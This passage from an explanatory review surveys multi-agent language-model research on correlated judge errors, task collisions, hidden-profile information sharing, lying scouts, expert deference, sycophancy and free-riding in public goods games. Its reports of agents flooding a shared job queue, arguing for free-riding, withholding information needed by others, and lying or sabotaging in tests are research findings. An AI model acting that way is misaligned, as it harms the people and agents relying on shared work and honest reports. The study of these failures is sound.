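The three leading models come from different companies, but their errors were much more alike than those of the small models. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this similarity. When a judge errs on only 8% of pairs, a few wrong labels would make up a large share of its apparent errors, and every good judge would be marked wrong on those same pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that changing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation, but they tested this on the small models, which made far more real errors.

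The effective number of judges does not measure how good the judges are. The three leading models had the least independent information but the most accurate majority vote. The number is more useful for deciding how much to trust the judges' agreement. If an owner wants ten agents to approve a release because one might miss a flaw, ten copies of a strong model may catch little more than one or two would.

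### When copies collide

Agents can also get in one another's way by making the same choice when each choice is perfectly sensible. Suppose 30 identical agents find a list of 30 equally important tasks. They can't communicate, so each picks one at random. The chance that no agent picks a particular task is

$$\left(\frac{29}{30}\right)^{30} \approx 0.36,$$

so they cover about 64% of the list, or 19 tasks. The other 11 agents duplicate somebody's work. Picking at random until every task has at least one agent would take about 120 agents on average.

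Identical agents do fairly well if they choose tasks at random. If each instead has a 60% chance of picking the same favourite task and otherwise picks at random from the rest, together they cover only about 36% of the list.

In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work in the code repository, named "mvp-game-loop". Agents that unknowingly share a branch name have to rename their branches, combine their work or risk overwriting it. In another experiment, agents had to write short stories on any subject, and several agents, in several runs, titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

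Anthropic attributes these shared mistakes to agents being "low variance". Two copies of a model differ only in their context and the software around them, so when these are similar, the copies tend to act alike even when they have many options. People in the same position would bring different backgrounds and habits.

When agents all act on the same idea at the same time, they can overload a shared resource because none holds back long enough for the queue to clear. Anthropic gave agents jobs to run on a system with limited capacity and no way to coordinate with one another. The agents wrote programs that tried to submit jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have handled, so this doesn't show how much capacity the agents wasted. Similarity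 may not be the only cause. An agent gains from asking more often than its rivals, so agents running on different models might have flooded the queue too.

The same tendency is useful when agents need to make matching choices. Two agents picked at random from the 30 had at least a 35% chance of having chosen the same branch name without communicating. That would have been an impressive result if the task had been to meet in one branch. Similar habits help agents use compatible file formats or guess where another agent has left its notes. They do harm when agents need to divide up a list, search different places or check one another's work.

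But copies don't always behave alike. In *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), language-model investors decided whether to withdraw money from a fund, and differences in their beliefs weakened their coordination. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that agents in simulated markets produced fewer booms and crashes than people did, but ended up with more similar portfolios. Those agents may have followed one another less than people do but thought more alike. Anthropic also expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different contexts and run on different companies' models.

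### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Hiding earlier choices stops cascades almost by definition, and the songs experiment shows how much difference it can make. Showing the counts without sorting by them is a less drastic change. Sorting increased the distance from independent choices in 12 of the 13 models. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced that distance by more than a third, although the winners remained nearly as unpredictable.

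Hiding earlier choices deprives agents of real information. In the cascade model, an agent that can't see those choices is wrong 33% of the time, compared with 20% for one that can follow others. Hiding choices also makes collisions worse, since an agent can't avoid a task without knowing that another agent has taken it.

For questions of fact, it is better to collect independent first judgements and then combine them. If the first 11 agents in the model each choose without seeing the others, their majority is wrong about 12% of the time. With 21 agents, this falls to about 6%. There is some evidence from real models too. In the data that *PACE* reanalysed, voting on first answers beat debating them. But these gains shrink quickly if the agents' errors are correlated.

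Agents could also publish their evidence along with their choices. In the cascade model, this helps a lot if every agent can see all the evidence. If each agent shares its test result only with the next one, wrong cascades can still form and last forever. Reporting a probability instead of just a choice should also help, because a cascade can't start while every change in an agent's evidence changes what it reports. This would require agents to give probabilities that reflect their evidence, and to share what they know. Agents often fail to share what they know in *hidden profile* tasks, where the best option becomes clear only if members pool facts that each holds alone.

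The evidence for mixing models is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the effective number of votes fell from 2.2 to 1.9. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, adding small models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges. The larger panel was slightly more accurate than the six alone but slightly less accurate than the three best models. On a second set of questions, about safety, the leading models had less of an advantage and the mixed panel did best, answering 71% correctly compared with 68% for the three best models. Mixing therefore seems most worthwhile when the added models are nearly as good as the rest and make different errors. Hashemi and colleagues used only one model in each world, so their experiment can't show whether a mixed population would resist cascades.

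Telling agents to trust themselves more isn't a simple fix. Hashemi and colleagues cite a study of 23 models in which measures that made a model resist wrong peers generally also made it less willing to accept correct ones. Better reasoning helped with both when a model could work out the answer itself, but the trade-off remained on harder questions and factual recall. More capable models may therefore follow wrong peers less often, but they may also share more of their remaining errors, as the leading judges did.

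The most reliable way to prevent collisions is to give each agent something different. If each agent has its own number and takes the task with that number, the agents can cover the whole list without exchanging messages. Computer networks have long handled crowded channels by making each device wait a random time before trying again, and the same method would probably have helped with the job queue.

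Agents can make the same mistakes even when they can communicate. When Anthropic asked a group of such agents to each build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of project, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on protocols, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions, their motives and how readily the model collaborates.

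A forum also shows agents what others have already chosen, which is how cascades start. Copying others is harmless for a convention, such as how to name branches or who may use the queue first, because any workable rule will do if everyone follows it. But if the agents are deciding whether the payments component is safe, each should record its own test result before reading the forum.

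## Do groups of agents use what each member knows?

Voting on independent first judgements works well when most agents are right on their own. But if each agent has seen only a misleading part of the evidence, they can all vote for the wrong option. To do better, they have to tell one another what they know.

### A hiring decision with hidden facts

Suppose the online shop needs a freelance engineer, and its three agents must choose between Asha and Ben. There are 11 equally important facts, seven in Asha's favour and four in Ben's. All three agents know the four facts in Ben's favour and the same one in Asha's. Each agent has also spoken to a different former client of Asha's and learned two more facts in her favour that the others don't know.

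| Agent | Facts for Asha | Facts for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Bug agent | 1 shared, 2 private | 4 shared |
| Feature agent | 1 shared, 2 private | 4 shared |
| Library agent | 1 shared, 2 private | 4 shared |
| All three together | 7 | 4 |

Each agent alone would choose Ben by four facts to three, so a vote before discussion would be unanimous and wrong. An agent would need to hear only two facts it didn't know to switch to Asha, because it would then have five facts for Asha and four for Ben.

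Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, used the same numbers to explain why discussion may not help. People tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact that everybody knows has more chances to come up. If each of $n$ members mentions each fact it knows with probability $p$, the group brings up a shared fact with probability

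$$1 - (1-p)^n,$$

but a private fact with probability only $p$. With $p = 0.3$, three agents mention a shared fact 66% of the time and a private one 30% of the time. With seven agents, the figures are 92% and 30%. A larger group therefore spends more of its discussion on what everybody already knows, even if nobody means to hold anything back.

In one experiment, students read about three invented candidates for student president and then met in groups of four. The best candidate had eight positive attributes, and the others had four each. When each student was given only two of the best candidate's eight positive attributes, groups tended to choose whichever candidate most members had preferred beforehand. When every student had all the facts, groups chose the best candidate 83% of the time, according to Open Textbooks. Winquist and Larson (1998) later found in *Information pooling* that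 the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much unshared information its members discussed.

### How do groups of language models do?

Anthropic ran a similar test with groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two job applicants or two properties. It ran 400 episodes per model and counted how often a majority voted for the better option after discussion. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose it about 85% of the time, while groups on the other Claude models chose it 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time. Random choice would have been right 50% of the time, so most of the groups were still following the misleading facts they had in common.

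*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduced HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people from a disaster. One agent knows that the river level is just below a bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. These facts rule out the bridge only when combined. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) ran HiddenBench with some newer models.

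| Experiment | Models | Group after discussion | One agent with every fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | About 85% | Nearly 100% |
| Anthropic | Other Claude models | 17% to 36% | Nearly 100% |
| Li and colleagues | Average of 15 models | 30% | 81% |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 15 | 67% | 98% |
| Babu and colleagues | Average of 12 models | 26% | 70% |
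| Babu and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43% | 95% |

The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Li and colleagues measured the share of individual agents that were right, while the others counted group votes. But nearly every model scored much lower in a group than alone.

Anthropic says that performance rises with a model's intelligence, but Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well a group would do. Anthropic's evidence for a steady trend is thin, since one model did far better than the others, which scored close together. Its results do show that good performance is possible, at least on Anthropic's own tasks.

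People also find these problems hard. On three of the HiddenBench tasks, discussion raised people's accuracy from 13% to 39%, while people who had all the facts scored 60%. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 1% to 23%, compared with 73% when it had all the facts. Discussion therefore closed about half the gap for people and about a third for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model.

### Why don't the facts come out?

Li and colleagues tested whether agents fail to share facts or fail to use them. On 18 tasks, they made each agent post everything it knew in its first message. Accuracy rose from 4% to 93% with GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 98% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the agents could use the facts once they were shared. The starting scores are oddly low, since GPT-4.1 had averaged 32% on the benchmark's four-agent tasks. But a rise from 32% to 93% would still be large.

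The test is hard partly because nobody tells the agents that their information differs. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents this, 37% were right, and an instruction to share everything raised this to 47%. Someone who sets up a real network often knows which agent has access to what, and could include this in the agents' instructions.

Larger groups gained less from discussion, which improved GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by only 1 point in groups of seven. This fits Stasser and Titus's reasoning, but the decline wasn't steady, and each group size above four was tested on only five tasks.

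Hidden-profile tasks are also unusual in that the private facts are always the useful ones. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, different notes on HiddenBench tasks. It was right 91% of the time with only the private facts and 6% with only the shared ones. A group could therefore score well on these tasks just by favouring facts that few members mention. The researchers then built 60 sets of facts in which the private ones could support either the right or the wrong option. On these sets, keeping the rarest facts worked no better on average than keeping facts at random.

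### One liar among four scouts

An agent that believes a report from only one colleague risks believing a false one. Anthropic tested this with a listener that makes 10 to 15 decisions about a world it can't see, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts each report part of the truth, with some overlap, but one of them lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decision. Nobody warns the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

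Suppose three scouts report the speed of traffic on the north road. Two correctly report 30 km/h and the third falsely reports 60. A listener that averages the reports gets 40, so it wrongly prefers the north road to a south road where traffic moves at 35. Anthropic used this kind of averaging as one baseline, called "trust everyone". Its other baseline, "learn who lies", ignores a scout once its reports contradict those of two others.

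As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy on routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Newer models also closed more of the gap between trusting everyone and detecting every lie. Anthropic says all its models understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but are not disposed to act on this unprompted. People learn early in childhood to track how accurate their informants are, according to research reviewed in *Under the Influence* (2026).

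The scouts' overlap makes this test easier than some real situations. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), a liar could be the only agent with a key piece of evidence, so no other first-hand report could expose the lie. One such liar substantially reduced the group's ability to work out the facts. Honest agents sometimes kept repeating the false evidence after the liar had left.

### Why more scepticism isn't a general fix

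The obvious cure for believing a lying scout is to distrust claims that only one agent makes. But in the hiring example, every useful private fact is a claim that only one agent makes. Suppose a share $t$ of lone claims are true, and a listener rejects each one with probability $k$. Its error rate is

$$t\,k + (1-t)(1-k).$$

If half of lone claims are true, the error rate is 50% for any $k$, because the listener rejects, on average, one true claim for every false one. If 90% are true, the best choice is to accept them all and be wrong 10% of the time. If most are false, the best choice is to reject them all. The listener can't separate true claims from false ones by changing its general level of scepticism. It needs other information about the claim or the agent making it.

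The two tests do offer such information. A hidden fact adds something that nobody else has reported, while a scout's lie contradicts other reports about the same road. An agent that looks for contradictions could pass both tests, and Mythos 5 did fairly well on both.

### Teams that average away their expert

Pappu and colleagues, from Stanford University, Emory University and Apple, tested how well a team of agents does when it knows which member is the expert. In one exercise, four agents imagine that they have crash-landed on the moon and rank 15 items by how useful they would be. The expert has NASA's reasoning about each item. The team discusses the ranking for four rounds and then votes. The team's error is the total distance between its ranking and NASA's.

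The researchers ran this exercise and two others with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024. The table shows how much larger the team's error was than the expert's.

| Exercise | Team doesn't know who the expert is | Team knows |
|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 79% larger | 82% larger |
| Lost at sea | 56% larger | 59% larger |
| Choosing a student president | 99% larger | 74% larger |

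Telling the teams who their expert was made little difference in the first two exercises, so they struggled mainly with following the expert. By contrast, earlier research found that human teams perform as well as their expert once they know who it is.

The conversations suggest that teams fell short of their experts because they compromised instead of deferring. In one, the expert explained why a heating unit shouldn't move up the list. Another agent agreed that the expert had made valid points, then proposed moving the unit up to eighth place as a compromise. In the moon and president exercises, teams that proposed more compromises fell further short of the expert, and teams that deferred more came closer. These are only correlations, and the pattern wasn't statistically significant in the sea exercise.

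Averaging also explains why larger teams would do worse. Suppose the expert correctly puts an item in 12th place and everyone else puts it in 4th. If a team of $n$ gives each opinion equal weight, it misses the right place by

$$8\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right),$$

which is 4 places with two agents, 6 with four and 7 with eight. Pappu and colleagues tested those three team sizes, and the shortfall grew with size in every exercise. The same habit limits the damage from a bad member. When they gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the result barely changed.

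They also tested teams that included newer models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
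| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

When the researchers told teams which member was strongest on each question, the teams lost between 4% and 24% compared with the last column, and beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. Without that help, which a real team would lack, teams scored slightly below the best single model on four benchmarks and well below it on MATH-500. The paper's abstract says that teams lose up to 41.1% even when they know who the expert is, but that figure is for the teams that weren't told.

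The evidence that teams ignore a known expert therefore comes mostly from small, older models doing ranking exercises. Ranking also makes compromise easy, since a team can place an item between the ranks two members propose but can't average two answers to a multiple-choice question.

### When a correct minority gives way

In a debate, an agent with the right answer may drop it because others disagree. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) calls this *sycophancy*, meaning that an agent puts harmony ahead of its task. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that debate can lower accuracy even when strong models outnumber weak ones.

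*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case with Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model. After training, it answered 65% of a set of maths problems correctly by itself. A version trained to consult two other agents scored 5% when both gave wrong answers. In training, one of the two had always been right, which would have encouraged it to copy.

Some agents that change their answers during a debate would have done so anyway, so *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compares debaters with agents that reconsider without seeing anyone else's answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that do yield to others still represent their original premise internally, so they may keep their earlier view in some form.

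Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when a correct minority can win. Their model uses three rates:

- $c$ is the chance that an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- $a$ is the chance that an agent that does this also adopts the answer privately.
- $\gamma$ measures how strongly visible disagreement moves agents towards the right answer, after subtracting moves away from it.

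When nearly everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the share of agents with the right answer by

$$1 - c\,a + (1-c)\,\gamma.$$

The minority grows if this exceeds 1, which happens when $c$ is below $\gamma/(\gamma + a)$. With $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, the threshold is about 0.55. The minority then grows by 27% a round if agents hide their disagreement 30% of the time, and shrinks by 17% a round if they hide it 70% of the time.

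The researchers estimated these rates for nine AI models by asking each agent for both a private and a public answer. As the model predicts, teams gained less from discussion when they hid more disagreement relative to their own threshold. This held on the researchers' hidden-profile task and two other benchmarks, but the result on a fourth was unclear. When the researchers forced agents to always state the majority's answer, the gain from discussion nearly disappeared.

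Models that reason before answering hid their disagreement less often, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily and mostly shared evidence for their own choice. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, revealed more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion. Models also gained more with reasoning switched off. But agents could post only a recommendation and at most one private clue per round, so strong reasoners could not explain their reasoning. Teams also recovered from a wrong majority more often than predicted, and they did so when agents revealed the hidden clues.

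### What helps?

The most direct evidence supports having agents state facts before opinions. Li and colleagues tested a procedure in which each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarises the evidence and votes. On the same 18 tasks as before, accuracy rose from 4% to 80% with GPT-4.1, from 17% to 73% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 4% to 74% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These gains did not require telling the agents that their information differed.

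Babu and colleagues instead used a controller that monitors the discussion and prompts particular agents for new evidence. Average accuracy was 83%, compared with 26% when agents took turns, and a version of the controller with fixed rules did as well as any other. But the controller can try out several possible messages before choosing one, which uses more computing power than taking turns.

Appointing an agent to disagree is less reliable. In Li and colleagues' tests, one dissenter raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. Sharing more information doesn't guarantee a better decision either. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), a language model that facilitated discussions between people got them to share more information, but Imel and colleagues note that the final decisions didn't improve.

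*When Truth Is Distributed* recommends tracking sources, which should help a group tell five independent observations from one observation that four agents have repeated. But labelling each fact with the agents who hold it can backfire. When Imel and colleagues did this, the models gave extra weight to facts with many names. The extra names added no evidence, because the researchers had given the shared facts to everyone. Removing the labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points when the private facts were the useful ones. A more useful label would identify who first observed a fact and how, without listing who repeated it.

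Weighting agents by their track record addresses the expert problem more directly. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, three colleagues are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the three all disagree with the expert, the odds in the expert's favour are

$$\frac{0.9/0.1}{(0.6/0.4)^3} = \frac{9}{3.375} \approx 2.7,$$

so the team should follow the expert, who will be right about 73% of the time. A majority vote would follow the other three.

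Agents may not use each other's track records even when they can see them. Zhou et al. showed small models five earlier rounds in which one agent was always right and another always wrong. When the two swapped roles in the final round, the models' accuracy often barely changed, which suggests that they were judging the latest answers and largely ignoring the history. Having models assess the other agents from the history alone, before seeing the new question, raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on a set of coding problems from 50% to 76% without extra training.

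Few real colleagues are always right or always wrong, so an agent would need far more than five rounds to tell a good one from an average one. Persistent agents could record how accurate each colleague has been, ideally separately for each kind of work. But past accuracy is a poor guide to motive. A supplier's agent may give the shop correct answers for months and still mislead it when it is deciding whether to buy the supplier's component.

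## Do agents free-ride or collude when their interests differ?

A group can fail even when every agent knows what needs doing and tells the truth about it. Suppose four firms sell through the same online shop, and each has its own agent working on the shop's code. All four firms benefit if somebody writes tests for the shared checkout page, but each would rather another firm's agent spent the tokens. An agent that shares in the benefit but does less than its share of the work is *free-riding*.

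### What an agent gains by holding back

Economists study free-riding with the *public goods game*. Each of $N$ players receives $e$ tokens and puts some of them, $c_i$, into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by $a$ and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. Player $i$ ends the round with

$$(e - c_i) + \frac{a\sum_j c_j}{N}.$$

The game poses a dilemma when $a$ is greater than 1 but less than $N$. For example, if four agents have 20 tokens each and $a = 1.6$, each token put in the pool becomes 1.6 tokens, so the group gains. But its contributor gets back only a quarter of that, or 0.4 tokens, and loses 0.6.

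| Agents that contribute all 20 tokens | Each contributor ends with | Each agent that withholds ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 32 | – |
| Three | 24 | 44 |
| Two | 16 | 36 |
| One | 8 | 28 |
| None | – | 20 |

An agent gains 12 tokens by withholding, whatever the others do. If all four withhold, each ends with 20 tokens instead of the 32 they would get if all contributed. Repeated play can make contributing worthwhile, as the folk theorem shows, but only if the agents can tell that somebody withheld.

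*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) models a group whose members share what they produce, and in which nobody can observe how hard each one works. Suppose an hour of testing adds 100 to the shop's value and costs the firm whose agent does it 40 in computing. The group gains 60, but if four firms share the value equally, that firm receives 25 and loses 15. With two firms it would receive 50 and gain 10, so the problem is worse in larger teams. Raising one firm's share would strengthen its incentive but weaken the others', because the shares can't add up to more than the whole.

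Some current models behave almost exactly as this theory predicts. Malenfant used Holmström's model to design the game in which an agent can pay to reveal a hazard to another. Paying becomes worthwhile once an agent's share of the team's reward passes a threshold. Like GPT-5.6 Sol, Nemotron-3 Ultra followed the payoffs closely. It paid in none of 405 decisions when its share was just below the threshold, and in 404 of 405 when its share was just above it.

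Like Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 understood the payoffs but often paid at a loss. It did so in 46% of the decisions where paying meant a loss. Some of the written explanations acknowledged the loss and prioritized protecting the other agent.

### Do reasoning models contribute less?

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that models trained to reason at length before answering are worse at cooperating. They had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of the public goods game, again with 20 tokens and a multiplier of 1.6. In each round, every agent first chose one of two groups. In one group, members could spend tokens from a second allowance of 20 to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three from the target. Members of the other group could not reward or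 punish. The prompt explained the rules but didn't tell the agents what to aim for.

| Model | Type | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Traditional | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Traditional | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Traditional | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | Traditional | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
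| o3-mini, high setting | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium setting | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low setting | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

People in the experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average. The researchers had GPT-4o classify the agents' stated reasons to find out why some models contributed so little. Agents whose contributions collapsed were 32 percentage points more likely than the cooperative ones to appeal to equilibrium strategy, and 28 points more likely to argue openly for free-riding. One o1-mini agent wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff because its group had no way to enforce cooperation. The agents' stated reasons may differ from what produced their choices.

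The table gives only mixed support to the idea that reasoning itself explains the difference. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the developer's training could be the cause instead. Within o3-mini, contributions rose with the amount of reasoning. But o1-preview and the high setting of o3-mini each had only one run, so those figures are very uncertain.

The experiments also date from January to March 2025, so all these models are now old. Later work has used other games and found a less consistent pattern. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three public goods games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer was a better predictor of its rate than its reasoning ability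 was.

Extended reasoning seemed to make little difference to cooperation in the two models that came in versions with and without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39% of the time in one version and 40% in the other, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended reasoning and 26.5% with it. Comparing versions of the same model isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing different models.

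The gap between the most and least cooperative models is harder to interpret. The nine leading models played only scripted opponents, once per setting, whereas the 16 cheaper ones also played one another. Many models reciprocate, so their cooperation rates depend on their opponents. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection, so it would cooperate far less in a group of GPT-5 Nano agents.

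Other recent reasoning models also cooperate conditionally. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. They responded to a partner's strategy more strongly than models without extended reasoning did. A network of such agents could therefore settle into either high or low contributions, depending on how its first few exchanges go.

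Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation depended heavily on the game. It was the top contributor in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, but in Affonso's games it cooperated only 14% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 22% after its opponent had defected. A shop owner could not predict from either result alone how a Llama agent will treat its neighbours.

A better-supported explanation for low contributions is the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven small open models at three stages of training, using public goods games with several rates of return. At the four-agent example's rate of 0.4 per token, with up to 40 past rounds visible, the raw models contributed in 57% of decisions. This fell to 34% after training on example responses and 31% after further training on preferences or rewards.

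The trained models also responded more to incentives. When the return on each token fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the fully trained models cut their contributions from 42% to 31%, while the raw models cut theirs only from 60% to 57%. The largest of these models has eight billion parameters, so the result may not extend to the much bigger models that companies use as agents.

### Can punishment, good examples or rules sustain cooperation?

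Punishment can remove the gain from withholding. In the four-agent game, an agent that withholds alone ends with 44 tokens. If each of the other three spends two tokens on punishing it, it loses 18 and ends with 26, less than the 32 it would have had by contributing. But a contributor that leaves the punishing to others saves two tokens, so agents can free-ride on enforcement too. If one of the three does so, the offender ends with 32, the same as if it had contributed.

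People in the original experiment punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded. Every model that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished at all. Groups of GPT-4o agents still had the highest payoffs. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, while each punishment destroys four. At its high setting, o3-mini contributed more than the other reasoning models, but its average payoff was only 37 tokens a round, probably because of heavy punishment. It would have had 40 if nobody had contributed or punished.

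Reward-based cooperation may be less robust than it looks, because these groups were made up of copies of one model and rarely included a determined free-rider. In a group whose agents have different owners, one agent may ignore rewards smaller than the 12 tokens it gains by withholding.

A gentler approach is to add agents that always contribute. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, ran 108 sessions with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each session had ten agents and ten rounds, and none, one or two of the agents were "anchors" scripted to always contribute everything. The sessions varied in whether agents saw each member's contribution or only the average, and in whether they knew when the game would end.

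Without anchors, agents typically began by contributing about 55% of their tokens and reduced this by around three percentage points a round. Adding one anchor stopped the decline, and adding two produced a slight rise. Showing each member's contribution helped about as much as adding one anchor. These figures exclude the anchors' own contributions.

The researchers also asked each agent to predict the others' average contribution. Agents in groups with anchors contributed more than agents in other groups because their groups were more generous, but they also took advantage of that generosity by contributing less relative to their predictions.

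The effect mostly disappeared once the anchors were gone. After the tenth round, each agent played a single round with nine strangers, keeping only a summary of what it had come to believe. Agents from groups with anchors contributed no more than the rest, and the choice of model mattered much more. Gemini 2.5 Flash still contributed generously, while GPT-4.1 contributed very little. The one exception was that GPT-4.1 agents that had played with two anchors and visible contributions gave about two more tokens than expected, out of a possible ten. The study tested many combinations, so this exception could easily be chance.

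Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied with a norm without adopting it. But the final round was a demanding test, because no later rounds remained in which generosity could be rewarded. Playing the game had also not changed the models themselves, so any lasting effect had to come from the summary. The practical lesson for a shop is to keep whatever sustains cooperation in place, whether that is a generous agent or a public record of who wrote which tests.

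Agents can also make rules for themselves. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong et al., 2025), agents fished from a shared lake. The stock regrew, but more slowly if the agents left too few fish. Nobody told the agents how their catch affected later rounds, so they had to learn this from experience. They could punish one another at some loss to themselves, see how well their peers were doing, and vote on a rule for the whole group. Each run ended after 50 rounds, or earlier if the stock collapsed or an agent starved.

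The researchers then removed the voting, the information about peers, or both. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, compared with 18 for groups with only information about peers and 27 for groups with only voting. One likely reason the information helped so little is that the most successful fisher in the short run is often the one that takes too much, so agents that copy it empty the lake faster.

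Voting worked especially well in groups that began with selfish instructions, such as to catch as much as possible while fish were plentiful. With voting alone, these groups lasted 38 rounds. But longer survival doesn't always mean more restraint, because agents could also starve by taking too little, as some groups with altruistic instructions did. Voting also helped some models much more than others. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 17 rounds, while groups running on the other two models lasted 32. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lasted longest of the seven models tested when fish regrew quickly, which is further evidence against a general link between reasoning and selfishness.

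### Does an agent at work have anything to gain?

In these games, an agent reads its payoffs in a prompt and then makes a choice. A deployed agent has no game tokens to keep, so any incentive to free-ride has to come from its training or instructions. A firm that tells its agent to keep its computing bill low has in effect given it the payoffs of the public goods game.

Instructions can outweigh a model's usual tendencies. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) ran a three-player public goods game with Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. When the prompt gave agents a selfish personality, all three models contributed 2% of the time or less. Agents also tended to stop contributing sooner when the game was in Vietnamese instead of English, with the same payoffs. Because the results depend so much on wording, they are a weak basis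 for predicting what agents will do in a code repository, where nobody describes the situation as a game.

Agents can also fail to help others even when they gain nothing by withholding help. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested agents on a task in which helping others was free, and told them to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To check whether the agents were unable or unwilling to help, the researchers automated one side of the communication. Several capable models still withheld information that others needed.

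Self-interest can't explain this, so changing payoffs alone is unlikely to fix it. An owner who sees one agent contributing little has to consider at least three possibilities: the agent may be responding to an incentive, idle for some other reason, or working hard on something another agent has already done.

People often put in less effort in a group than they would alone, which psychologists call *social loafing*. *Grounded Predictions of Teamwork as a One-Shot Game* (2024) treats this as a form of free-riding and also describes the opposite, in which people work harder because they expect a colleague to fall short. Several papers have applied the idea to language models, but they often measure something else. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) measures "cognitive loafing", but its agents don't exchange live messages, so it is closer to a test of yielding to peer pressure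 than of effort in a working team.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures how much each additional agent adds to a debate. It fits a curve in which a group of $N$ produces as much as $N^t$ individuals would without any losses. For debating agents, $t$ was at most 0.13, so eight agents produced no more than the equivalent of 1.3. In the human groups used for comparison, $t$ was between 0.49 and 0.90, so eight people produced the equivalent of 2.8 to 6.5.

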